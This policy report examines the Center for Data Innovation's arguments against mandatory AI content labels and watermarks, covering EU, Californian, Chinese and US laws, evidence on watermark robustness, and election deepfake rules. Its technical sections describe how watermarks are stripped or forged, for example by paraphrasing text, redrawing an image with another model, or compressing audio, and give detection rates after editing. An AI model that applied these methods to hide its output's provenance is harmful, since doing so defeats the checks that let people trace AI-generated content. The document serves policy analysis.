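# The Center for Data Innovation on AI content labeling, watermarking and deepfake laws

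## The Center for Data Innovation and the labeling laws it responded to

The Center for Data Innovation is a research institute on data, technology and public policy, with staff in Washington, London and Brussels. It is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which describes itself as a nonprofit, nonpartisan think tank. The Center's stated aim is to promote policies that "maximize the benefits of data-driven innovation". In 2024 and 2025 it argued against labeling mandates, which are laws that require AI-generated content to carry a visible or machine-readable mark.

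Lawmakers took up such mandates because generative AI now produces text, pictures, voices and video that people easily mistake for human work or real recordings. They worried about misinformation, fraud, imitation of artists' work, and deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic media that appear to show a person saying or doing something they never did. Labels seem like an easy remedy because they tell people what a machine made and let them judge it for themselves. The Center argued that labels are too easy to remove and that AI origin is the wrong thing to flag. It preferred voluntary records of a piece of content's origin and editing history, known as provenance, and laws against particular harms.

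### The authors and their texts

Daniel Castro and Justyna Lisinska did most of the writing. Castro directs the Center and is a vice president of ITIF, with degrees in foreign service and information security. Lisinska was a policy analyst at the Center when the main texts appeared. She has a doctorate in web science and had previously worked on policy for autonomous systems at King's College London.

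The Center published a column on deepfakes in 2020, but most of its work dates from 2024. In February of that year, Castro testified to the Alaska State Senate on AI, deepfakes and cybersecurity. In July, Castro and Lisinska published an article calling the watermarking requirement in the EU's AI Act a "misstep". Lisinska then published articles on images in August, text in September and audio in October. The Center also filed comments in August with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, on its proposal for AI disclosures in political advertising. Lisinska and Castro's *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024), published on December 16, gathers the earlier articles into one argument and is the Center's fullest statement on the subject. The Center gave further testimony in Alaska in April 2025.

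### Three ways to mark content

Lisinska and Castro sort the available techniques into watermarks, digital fingerprints and cryptographic metadata.

A watermark is a signal inside the content itself, like the faint portrait in a banknote that is visible against the light. AI image generators can add one by changing pixel values too slightly for the eye to notice. Audio systems add sounds that listeners cannot hear, and video systems hide data in every frame. Text generators favor certain words, creating a pattern that software can check for. Some watermarks are visible, but the most effective ones are hidden, and reading a hidden one usually requires a proprietary tool for that particular system. Putting too much information in a watermark reduces the quality of the content, and editing the content can weaken or erase the watermark.

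Digital fingerprinting identifies content without changing it. Software computes a code from the pixels, frames, words or sound waves, and a database stores the code with facts such as who made the item, when, and whether AI was involved. Song-recognition apps work in much the same way, turning a few seconds of music into a code and looking for a match. The method can only find content that somebody has already registered, and it may fail if someone alters the content substantially.

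Cryptographic metadata is information about a file, such as its creator and date, protected by a digital signature. If anyone changes the signed information, the signature no longer matches, which reveals the tampering. But the metadata is easy to remove from a file, by accident or on purpose. The best-known standard for it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and the Center wants publishers and governments to adopt that standard voluntarily.

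A law that requires content to be marked in machine-readable form does not necessarily require a watermark. Lisinska and Castro acknowledge this in their summary of the AI Act, which lists metadata tags, cryptographic methods, logging and fingerprints as acceptable techniques alongside watermarks. The phrase "AI Watermarking Requirement" in their July 2024 title was therefore narrower than the law.

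### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 assigns separate duties to providers, who build AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use those systems professionally. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), providers must mark AI-generated or AI-manipulated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect their origin, and deployers must clearly label deepfakes. Deployers must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform people on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

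The visible label is therefore required on much less content than the hidden, machine-readable mark. An AI-written product description needs only the mark, but a company that publishes a fake video of a minister must add a label that viewers can see. Lisinska and Castro describe the provider's duty but omit the deployer's, which is the part of Article 50 that deals most directly with deception.

Providers must make the marking effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as is technically feasible, and they may take cost into account. The technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng, 凤凰网科技, in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), notes exemptions for systems that assist with editing and do not substantially change the user's input, and for systems that the law authorizes for detecting or preventing crime.

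Article 50 began to apply on August 2, 2026, with one exception. In July the EU had amended the AI Act through a regulation that lawyers call the Digital Omnibus. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the regulation gave providers until December 2 to meet the marking duty in Article 50(2) for systems that were on the market before August 2. Systems that reached the market on or after August 2 had to comply at once. The regulation did not extend the deadline for the deployer's duty, according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me*, and nobody has to mark content from before August 2.

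That grace period ended on December 2, 2026, and the marking duty now covers both old and new systems. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% figure that has circulated in the Chinese press applies to a separate ban, which took effect the same day, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

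Enforcement has barely started. Poland's AI office opened on October 28, 2026, and 凤凰网科技 describes it as the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to begin operating. It can inspect companies, order them to fix or switch off a system, and fine them. The common technical standards for marking and detection are still in draft, so providers have a binding duty before it is settled exactly how to meet it. A voluntary Code of Practice from June 2026 partly fills that gap.

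### California's AI Transparency Act

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, Senate Bill 942, in September 2024. In its original form, the *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), part of the state's Business and Professions Code, applied to companies whose generative AI systems had more than one million monthly visitors or users. These companies had to offer a free tool that anyone could use to check whether their system had made or altered a picture, video or recording, and they had to let users add a visible label. They also had to put a "latent disclosure", a mark that people do not readily perceive, into the media their systems created. This mark had to include a unique identifier and identify the company, the system and its version, and the time of creation. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

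The law was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but an October 2025 amendment, Assembly Bill 853, postponed it to August 2, 2026, the same day as Article 50. (*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from the office of the law's author, Senator Josh Becker, gives a date one day earlier than the statute's.) Senate Bill 1000, whose text CalMatters (2026) publishes, rewrote much of the law and took effect on September 30, 2026.

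The Center's account of the law needs checking against both versions, because its objection to "unremovable" labels depends on what legislators actually demanded.

| | The Center's summary, December 2024 | SB 942 as passed | The Act since September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Over one million monthly users | Over one million monthly visitors or users | Any maker of a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California |
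| What carries the hidden mark | "Every piece of AI-generated content" | Images, video and audio | Images, video and audio, except after minor changes such as cropping |
| Durability of the hidden mark | "Unremovable" | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, where technically feasible | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with, where technically feasible |
| Visible label | The user's choice | The user's choice | Companies need not offer one |

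The summary overstates the law in two places. The Act does not require text to be marked, although its definition of generative AI includes systems that write. Lisinska's case against watermarking text may be sound, but it does not apply to California. The word "unremovable" also omits the law's limit on what companies must do. The law requires only what is feasible, so a company has not automatically broken it if a skilled attacker removes its mark. Lisinska and Castro later criticize mandates for "unremovable labels", which are easier to argue against than the statute's actual requirement.

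Their use of the word "watermark" is more defensible. The Act doesn't specify a technique, so a company could in principle put the disclosure in metadata. But TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out that C2PA concedes in its explainer that people can remove its metadata. The durability requirement therefore pushes companies toward watermarks, including ones that help software find a lost record.

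Senate Bill 1000 dropped the option of a visible label and kept the hidden mark. The legislature found that visible and hidden information can contradict each other and so damage trust, and that provenance technology "is still developing". The bill also allowed companies to send users to a third party's checking tool. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) stresses how many more businesses the Act now covers. Legislators abolished the user threshold and removed television, streaming and film services from an exemption that now applies only to certain video games. They also exempted assistive technology for people with disabilities until 2029.

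More duties begin on January 1, 2027. Social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users must detect provenance data that follows a recognized standard, show it to users and not knowingly strip it out. Websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly host one that fails to add the required disclosures. This provision targets a gap the Center had pointed out, that bad actors can turn to open source models that add no watermark. From 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must let users attach a record of origin to what they capture, and must switch the feature on by default where feasible. California's scheme will then cover human-made recordings too, which the Center also wants, but on a voluntary basis.

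Newsom also signed a ban on deleting digital watermarks, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Such a ban makes it an offense to remove a watermark, but does not make watermarks harder to remove.

### China's rules

China legislated earlier than either. Its provisions on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, voices and video, took effect on January 10, 2023. As Lisinska and Castro summarize them, they require service providers to watermark AI-generated content and to add a visible mark to what their systems create or edit. A broader set of labeling measures followed on September 1, 2025, after the Center's report. These cover text, images, audio and video, and require one label that people can perceive and another in the file's metadata. China thus requires visible labels from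 the companies that generate content, while Article 50 requires them from deployers and only for certain material.

### The federal bills of 2026

The United States has no equivalent national mandate. The only federal labeling bill in the Center's 2024 survey, from Senator Pete Ricketts, would have required a watermark on all AI-generated material but never left committee. Two bills from 2026 are narrower.

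Senator Brian Schatz introduced the US Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026*, which would require both a visible label and a machine-readable one on images, video and audio. It applies only where AI has materially changed the meaning of the content and a reasonable person would think the result was made without AI. A convincing fake photograph would therefore need labels even if it was harmless, while an obvious cartoon would not. The bill would also require large platforms to make a good-faith effort to combat the "liar's dividend", the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine footage as AI-generated. Anyone who markets tools for stripping labels in order to deceive would face damages, but researchers could remove labels to test how strong they are.

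In the House, Representatives Valerie Foushee, Don Beyer and James Moylan reintroduced the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act on April 24, 2026. S&P Global (2026) reports that the bill would require machine-readable disclosures in images, video and audio, but only guidelines for text. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would convene task forces on the technical standards, and the Federal Trade Commission would have two years to write the rules. The duties would start 90 days after the rules took effect. Adobe endorsed the bill. Lisinska and Castro name Adobe among the major backers of C2PA, the voluntary standard they prefer, so at least one supporter of that standard sees no conflict between it and a mandate.

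Neither bill had become law when California's Act took effect in August, and Becker could still describe the state as acting "in the absence of federal leadership".

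## The case against mandatory labels and watermarks

The Center opposes mandatory labels and watermarks because it considers them too unreliable to depend on. Better engineering could solve that problem, but the Center also argues that even a perfect mark would not prevent the harm, because it would show which tool made the content and not whether the content is false or cruel.

Besides the problems of easy removal and proprietary detection tools, Lisinska and Castro cite the unmarked output of open source models and of countries that require no marking. They also argue in *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep* (2024) that improving one property of a watermark often damages another. A sturdier watermark usually needs more prominent changes, which lower the content's quality.

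A missing mark therefore does not show whether content is AI-generated. A picture without one may be a photograph, an AI picture from a country with no marking law, or an AI picture that has lost its mark. Companies that mark their output acknowledge this. *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists heavy editing, short passages and stripped metadata among the reasons Claude's work may carry no detectable mark. It also warns that a mark does not prove Claude wrote the text, since someone may only have asked it to proofread.

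Lisinska and Castro's December 2024 report cites little research to support its technical claims. For the claim that people can remove watermarks, its endnotes cite a 2023 University of Maryland news item, Google DeepMind's product page for its SynthID watermark, and Lisinska's own three articles. The endnotes cite no research paper on watermarking. Better evidence has appeared since, and it varies a good deal between images, text and audio.

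### Images

A small visible logo can be cropped out, and a logo repeated across the whole picture spoils it. Lisinska, in *Watermarking in Images Will Not Solve AI-Generated Content Abuse* (2024), therefore focuses on invisible watermarks. Some survive cropping or rotation, but she writes that none has resisted every persistent attempt to remove it, and that researchers eventually find a way around each new defense.

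The European Commission's own technical study, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), largely supports this view. It concludes that several techniques are promising but none is a complete solution in every context. An attacker can remove a mark by feeding the picture into a second AI model, which redraws almost the same picture without it. Fritz also describes forgery, in which an attacker makes unmarked content look marked to a detector. Lisinska and Castro leave forgery out, although it would help their case because a forged mark could make a genuine photograph look like an AI fake.

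The study gives less support to the idea that making a watermark more robust must reduce image quality. The Tree-Ring watermark hides a pattern in the random noise an image generator starts from, which makes the pictures worse and less varied. The newer PRC watermark uses an error-correcting code to choose a fresh pattern for every picture. Fritz reports that this preserves quality and that the code makes the watermark robust, so the trade-off depends on the design. A watermark that tolerates small edits is also easier to forge, because slightly altered content still passes as valid, and this trade-off may be harder to avoid.

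Since no single technique is enough, regulators have turned to combinations. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) commits the companies that sign it to marking images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata and a watermark that people cannot perceive. They must also offer a detection tool, normally for free, and may not sell or promote tools for defeating the marks. The European Commission has assessed the Code as adequate for showing compliance with Article 50.

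OpenAI already uses both metadata and Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark on its images because, as its paper *Advancing content provenance* explains, a screenshot or a change of file format can destroy metadata. OpenAI's use of a rival's watermark also weakens the Center's complaint that every developer uses its own method.

It is still unclear how strong a mark must be, because Article 50 does not define its quality requirements in measurable terms, as *Transparency as Architecture* (Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) points out. Until recognized benchmarks exist, the Code lets companies rely on their own documented tests, subject to review by the authorities. The paper also describes a problem that the Center missed. Developers train other AI systems on synthetic pictures, and if those pictures are watermarked, a system may learn the watermark as though it were part of the subject.

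Good techniques help only if companies adopt them. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, audited 50 widely used image generators. They chose ten from companies that run their own models, 30 from the top results in Apple's App Store and Google Search, and ten from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They asked each generator for a picture of a PhD student and for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then checked the images for metadata, known watermarks and visible labels.

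Nineteen of the 50 generators (38%) added a machine-readable mark, and five of those marked only some of their pictures. Twelve used metadata, and eight used an invisible watermark. Nine generators (18%) put a visible label on the deepfake, but users of five could avoid it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. The other four (8%) always applied one. Eight of the ten companies with their own models marked their pictures, but the marks often did not carry over to apps that other firms built on the same models.

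The audit may have missed watermarks that companies kept secret, but it confirms the Center's warning that unmarked AI pictures are plentiful. It measured what companies did before any EU law compelled them to mark images, so it is better evidence about voluntary marking than about mandates. Rijsbosch and colleagues think the large companies left out visible labels because labels spoil the product for users, not because of cost or technical difficulty. A law requiring labels can overcome that kind of reluctance.

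### Text

Text has fewer places to hide a signal than a picture, because changing letters produces gibberish. In *Why Watermarking Text Fails to Stop Misinformation and Plagiarism* (2024), Lisinska argues that users can defeat a watermark made of word choices if they paraphrase the text, translate it or generate only short replies.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, proposed an early watermark design. Before the model picks each word, software draws up a random "green list" of words and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from it. The list changes from word to word, so readers notice nothing. A detector with the rule for generating the lists can rebuild them and count how many of the words were green.

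Suppose each list contains half of all words. Someone who has never seen the lists will still write a green word about half the time, so 200 human words should contain about 100 green ones. The detector needs to know whether a higher count could be luck. It computes a score, z, that measures how far the count lies above the expected number, in units of the typical chance variation (the standard deviation). For a text of n words with g green ones:

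z = (g − n/2) ÷ (√n/2)

With 200 words, the standard deviation is about 7. A count of 140 is 40 above the expected 100, which gives a z-score of 5.7.

| Text | Words | Green words | z | Chance that unmarked text has as many green words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI text, unedited | 200 | 140 | 5.7 | About 1 in 130 million |
| The same text after rewriting | 200 | 112 | 1.7 | About 1 in 19 |
| Short AI reply | 20 | 14 | 1.8 | About 1 in 17 |

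A detector set to wrongly flag one in 100 human texts requires a z-score of about 2.3. The rewritten text and the short reply both score below that. The short reply has the same share of green words as the unedited text, 70%, but 20 words are too few to rule out luck. At that share, a text needs about 34 words to reach 2.3. Rewriting lowers the share to 56%, because the words that replace green words are green only half the time, and the text would then need about 375 words.

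Rewriting can damage a watermark out of proportion to the number of words changed. In many designs, the detector checks each word using the ones before it, so one changed word spoils several checks. If every check depends on a word and the four before it, changing a random quarter of the words leaves only about 24% of the checks intact.

In July 2024 Lisinska and Castro wrote that watermarking text reliably "may not even be possible". Two years later, companies began watermarking text on a large scale because of Article 50. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. When "overcast" and "grey" would work equally well, a model normally uses a random number to choose between them. The watermark replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and the previous few words, without favoring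 particular words. Anyone with the key can later test whether the choices fit it.

Google DeepMind tried the method on part of the traffic to its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Text watermarks therefore don't have to make the writing noticeably worse. But they only work where the model can choose between different words. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, where the only correct next word is "Mathematica". Computer code and lightly proofread human writing also limit the choices available. Anthropic expects the watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

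OpenAI's figures on edited text are less encouraging. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's detector catches about 80% of passages of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) when tuned for a false alarm rate of 1%. It catches 17% once a quarter of the words have changed. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays. If nobody edits them, the detector finds about 80 of the AI essays and wrongly flags about nine of the others. If people change a quarter of the words in each AI essay, it finds about 17 and still wrongly flags about nine, so about a third of the essays it flags are human-written. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

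A small outside test supports the same conclusion. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) tested an open source version of SynthID-Text on answers to five prompts in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*. The detector recognized four of the five originals, but none of the ten versions that another AI model had paraphrased or summarized. The test is weak evidence because the four originals scored less than 0.01 above the detection threshold, so even a slight drop in score would have made the detector miss them.

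The Code of Practice accounts for all this. For plain text, which cannot carry metadata, it requires only the watermark, and only in passages of more than 200 tokens. It also lets companies restrict their text detectors to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because the results could mislead the public. Anthropic's detector is open only to organizations of that kind and to some business customers. Ordinary readers still cannot check an article for the watermark, so the law has so far done little to help them tell whether AI wrote it.

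### Audio

In *Audio Watermarking Won't Solve the Real Dangers of AI Voice Manipulation* (2024), Lisinska notes that compressing a file can be enough to remove an audio watermark. Developers have responded by repeating the signal in every section of a recording so that it survives cropping, but she argues that skilled attackers can still erase it. She cites no tests of particular systems, and the Commission's study covers only images and video, so there is less evidence on robustness for audio than for the other media.

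Lisinska's better argument is that a watermark does not help people who hear a fake voice on the phone. Someone who gets a desperate call from what sounds like a relative will not stop to look for a hidden signal. The fake robocall of President Biden in 2024 would have worked just as well with a watermark, because nobody's phone was checking for one. Phones could check only by analyzing every call, which she calls "a surveillance nightmare" and thinks would often be illegal. This argument applies to live calls, but video sites and podcast hosts can check uploaded recordings without listening in on anybody.

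### Whether an imperfect mark is useful

Lisinska writes that, for audio, "imperfect protection offers little value". Defenders of watermarks reply that they aim for less than perfection. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* describes a realistic goal as making evasion hard enough that most AI content remains identifiable. Most people who post AI pictures use a popular service and have no reason to remove its mark, so the mark will still identify their pictures even if a determined forger could erase it. Brookings concedes that watermarks will be of limited use where the stakes are high, which is where forgers try hardest.

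Fernandez, Level and Furon, in *What Lies Ahead for Generative AI Watermarking*, go further and call robustness "not truly problematic". They see bigger open questions in how people should use and trust a detector's result and how different companies' systems can work together. Fernandez and Furon have designed watermarks themselves, so they have some stake in the technique. OpenAI's figures also suggest that their confidence about robustness is not warranted for text.

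Nemecek and colleagues accept most of the Center's technical criticism but conclude that the law should be stricter, with shared robustness tests, independent audits and penalties. They argue that companies have little reason to build strong watermarks voluntarily, because announcing a weak one brings the same good publicity, and a company that marks its output before its rivals do may lose customers to them.

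The Center is right that marks can be removed and that politicians who promised more than they can deliver deserve criticism. It quotes Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, who presented watermarking as the way to identify what AI has made. A removable mark can still help a platform sort millions of ordinary uploads, though it cannot show that a suspicious video is genuine.

### When the label works and the harm remains

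Even if every label and watermark worked, a fake nude picture labeled as fake would still humiliate the person in it, as Lisinska points out. A picture that copies a protected work would still infringe copyright. Lisinska and Castro expect people who spread political deception to keep sharing labeled fakes, because many viewers overlook or misunderstand labels. People also tend to believe content that fits their existing views, whether or not it is labeled.

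One argument against mandatory labels and watermarks is technology neutrality, the principle that a rule should treat the same conduct alike whether or not someone used AI. Without AI, an impersonator can still fake a politician's voice, someone can doctor a photo, and a student can pay another person to write an essay. A rule that applies only to AI-generated content misses all of these cases and covers much harmless material.

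The principle is more convincing as a guide to punishment than as an objection to disclosure. A labeling law does not forbid anyone to use AI, and it can exist alongside laws on copyright and sexual abuse. AI also changes the scale of the problem because, as Lisinska acknowledges, it makes old abuses "even easier". Rijsbosch and colleagues found that most of the apps that named their underlying model relied on a handful of developers, so a duty on those developers could reach many apps at once. No comparable duty could reach everyone who owns photo-editing software. However, a label does very little for a person depicted in a fake nude picture.

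The Center also thinks labels cause harm. Readers may distrust an accurate report because it is labeled "AI-generated", and trust a misleading article because it has no label. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* (2026) raises a similar worry about Claude's watermark. A scientist who asks Claude to put hard-won ideas into fluent English gets the same mark as someone who generates empty advice for LinkedIn. A hidden watermark carries this stigma only when someone runs a detector, whereas every reader sees a visible label.

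*People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested visible labels on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants found headlines with an AI label less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label, and it arose because participants assumed that AI had written everything without human supervision. This supports the Center's claim about stigma, though the penalty is modest and a clearer label might reduce it.

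Labels work better against misleading pictures. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, showed misleading AI-generated images to 7,579 Americans. Some labels explained how the image was made, and others warned that it might mislead. Every label reduced belief in the claim accompanying the image, but labels that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post.

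Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages shifted their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Telling readers that AI wrote a message did not significantly change how much it persuaded them, how accurate they thought it was or whether they meant to share it, even though nearly 95% of those who saw a label naming an author believed the label.

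The type of content labeled probably explains much of the difference. A picture serves as evidence that something happened, so learning that AI made it removes a reason to believe the claim, while an argument is equally sound whether or not AI wrote it. The Center is therefore right that labels do little against persuasion, but wrong if it means that they do nothing against deceptive images. All three studies relied on surveys, and what people say they would share may differ from what they do share.

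The Center also claims that labeling some content makes unlabeled falsehoods more believable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that when some false headlines carried warnings, people judged the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate. Readers have less reason to take a missing AI label as a sign that a story is true, because an AI label is only about origin, while the warnings in the study came from fact-checkers and were about whether the headlines were true.

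## Election deepfakes: disclosure of deception instead of disclosure of AI

The Center wants to make it illegal for campaigns and other political organizations to knowingly spread materially deceptive media that uses someone's likeness, with the intent to damage a candidate's reputation or turn voters against the candidate. The ban would not apply if a clear and conspicuous notice tells viewers that the content is fake. The Center opposes requiring campaigns to disclose that they used AI.

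This is a disclosure rule, so a campaign could still run a fake video of its opponent if it told viewers the video was fake. The Center does not define "materially deceptive", but the phrase generally means media that falsely depicts a person in a way likely to mislead viewers about something important, whatever tool was used to make it.

### The 2020 column

In the 2020 Government Technology column *Deepfakes Are on the Rise*, Castro called two 2019 state laws "good steps" against campaigns that attack opponents with deepfakes. Texas had made it a crime to publish deepfake videos within 30 days of an election if they were intended to harm a candidate or influence the result. California had banned deepfakes within 60 days of an election if they were intended to deceive voters or harm a candidate's reputation, with exceptions for satire, news broadcasters and videos clearly labeled as fake.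 Castro warned that the laws would not stop foreign interference and noted that some free-speech advocates objected to them.

The column treats deepfakes as AI products and supports laws against spreading them maliciously. It does not mention technology neutrality. It also says that websites will need to take such content down, perhaps under federal rules. By 2025 the Center was advising state lawmakers to leave websites out of their election laws. The two positions are compatible, because the Center later objected to a patchwork of state rules, but it had stopped asking for takedowns.

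### The FCC's proposed rule

The Center makes the neutrality argument in its response to the FCC's proposal, which the commission adopted in July 2024 by a 3–2 party-line vote, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), would have required radio and television stations to ask buyers of political ads whether the ads contained AI-generated content. If they did, the station would have had to announce that the ad "contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence" and put a notice in its online public file of political ads. Cable and satellite companies would have had the same duty for programming under their own control. The rule would have applied to ads about issues as well as candidates, but would not have banned any of them.

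The FCC defined AI-generated content as images, audio or video "generated using computational technology or other machine-based system" that depict a person's appearance, speech or conduct, or an event or situation. It specifically included AI voices that sound human and AI actors that look human.

In its August 2024 filing, *Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements*, the Center called this distinction arbitrary. A campaign would need an announcement if it used AI to remove a stranger from a photo's background, but not if it did so by hand. Many campaigns might not know that their editing software uses AI. The Center is probably right about what the FCC intended, since the announcement mentions only AI. But "computational technology," read literally, could include ordinary computer graphics, so the definition may have been even broader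 than the Center feared.

The filing also repeats the Center's warning that AI labels can mislead people about what to trust. It adds that because the FCC has no authority over social media or streaming, viewers used to hearing announcements on television might assume that an unlabeled online ad contained no AI. The Center thought the agency was regulating AI because it could not regulate truth in political ads, and wanted it to leave the matter to state and federal election law.

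The proposal never became a rule. Broadcast Law Blog's *AI in Political Attack Ads* reports that the FCC, the Federal Election Commission and Congress all tried and failed to produce national rules. Brendan Carr, one of the two dissenters, had accused the FCC of echoing a Democratic Party initiative just before an election (*Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, 2024). Carr, who now chairs the agency, said in December 2025 that it would consider a separate measure, a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules (Roy, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*, 2025).

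### Four ads under the two rules

Suppose a campaign buys television time for each of the ads below and knows how each was made.

| Ad | The FCC's proposed rule | The Center's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A photo of the campaign's own candidate, with closed eyes opened by AI | Probably an AI announcement | Nothing |
| The candidate's own speech, translated by AI and spoken in a copy of the candidate's voice | An AI announcement | Nothing |
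| An impersonator's fake recording of the opponent, made without AI | Nothing | A notice that the recording is fake |
| An AI-made recording of the opponent saying something invented | An AI announcement | A notice that the recording is fake |

The FCC's rule would require the same announcement for the faithful translation and the invented quote, so voters could not tell from the announcement which one to distrust. It would also require no announcement for the impersonator. If the aim is to warn voters when someone is deceiving them, the Center's rule handles all four cases correctly.

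However, the FCC's rule would be easier to apply. An ad buyer can usually say whether an ad contains AI-generated material, but campaigns will dispute whether it is materially deceptive and whether they meant to hurt someone with it. The retouched photo becomes a hard case if the campaign uses the same software to darken or age its opponent's face. The Center mentions edits like these to show that AI and older tools can do the same thing, but does not say whether such edits would need a notice.

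To show that ads mislead without AI, the Center's filing cites stock footage of Italian fighter jets presented as American and of a Russian oil rig used to represent American natural resources. The Center's own rule would not require a notice for either, because neither uses anyone's likeness to harm a candidate.

### The five principles of the Alaska testimony

On April 29, 2025, Castro testified on Alaska's Senate Bill 2, which covered election deepfakes and state agencies' use of AI. ITIF's *Testimony to the Alaska State Legislature* (2025) repeats the rule from the FCC filing almost word for word and adds five principles for writing it into law.

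The principle of technology neutrality underlies the others. Castro gives the example of the actor Tina Fey, who impersonated the vice-presidential candidate Sarah Palin without AI.

Lawmakers should also allow beneficial uses. A candidate might consent to an AI video that answers voters' questions or speaks a language the candidate does not know. Castro argues that voters would stop noticing labels if the law required them on all such content.

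The notice should warn about deception, not about AI. Castro recommends wording from California's Elections Code, "This [image/audio/video] has been manipulated", but that wording doesn't fit the Center's own rule well. A recording of an impersonator may be unedited, and a photo that someone has merely brightened has, strictly speaking, been manipulated. A plain statement that the candidate never said or did what the ad shows would work better.

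Enforcement has to be fast, because a campaign could otherwise release a deepfake a few days before the vote and face no consequences until afterwards. Castro would let candidates ask a court to stop the ad, and sue for compensation and punitive damages.

State election law should apply to the political organizations that make and share deepfakes, not to the email providers, video services and social networks that carry them. If every state told platforms how to handle political content, the rules would overlap and conflict.

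Castro concedes that such a law would not stop foreign adversaries, who are out of its reach, or individuals making parody or criticism independently of any political organization, whom the First Amendment protects. Senate Bill 64, the Alaska bill that advanced furthest, does not take up the idea. It passed both chambers without its election deepfake provision, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*.

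### Groups that want stronger rules, and one that wants none

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, shared the Center's worry about vague announcements but concluded that the FCC should go further. Fergusson (2024), in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, pointed out that an AI-generated jingle and a deepfake of an opponent would get the same announcement. A politician could also exploit the vagueness by claiming that genuine footage in an ad was AI-generated. EPIC wanted the announcement to identify what AI had made, such as a depiction of a candidate, and stations to record any watermarks in their public files.

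A 2026 attack ad on James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate, shows why the detail in a label matters. Broadcast Law Blog describes a convincing AI version of Talarico reading aloud what were apparently his own tweets and adding approving remarks such as "so true". The ad had a small "AI Generated" label in one corner. Neither that label nor the Center's "manipulated" would show viewers that the tweets were apparently real but the performance was invented, while EPIC's approach at least could.

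EPIC also urged the FCC to restrict stations from knowingly airing deceptive AI content, much as its rules already do for harmful hoaxes. Such a restriction would be hard to apply to candidates' own ads, because federal law forbids broadcasters from censoring them.

The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that supports campaign finance disclosure, defends both AI disclaimers and bans on fraudulent deepfakes. In McAllen and Shimek (2025), *Brief of Campaign Legal Center as Amicus Curiae*, it argues that AI deserves special attention because realistic fakes used to take skill or special software and are now cheap and easy to make. This is the best answer to the Center for Data Innovation's neutrality principle. But one of the brief's own examples did not require AI. Someone slowed down a 2019 video of Representative Nancy Pelosi to make her appear drunk, and one Facebook post of it was shared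 91,000 times.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, opposed the FCC's proposal on different grounds. Corn-Revere, London and colleagues (2024), in *Comments of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression*, argue that Congress never gave the FCC this power and that a required announcement is compelled speech. The government would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, which means proving that the rule serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. They doubt the government could do so, since the FCC offered little evidence of harm and its rule could cover only a small share of political media.

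FIRE and the Center agree that the announcement would stigmatize honest ads. Both would also rather put duties on the speaker than on the messenger. Corn-Revere and colleagues cite a federal appeals court that struck down Maryland's disclosure rules for online political ads, partly because the rules burdened platforms. Yet FIRE's main argument also applies to the Center's proposal, because a notice saying "this is fake" is still speech that the government compels.

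### Kohls v. Bonta and the Hawaii ruling

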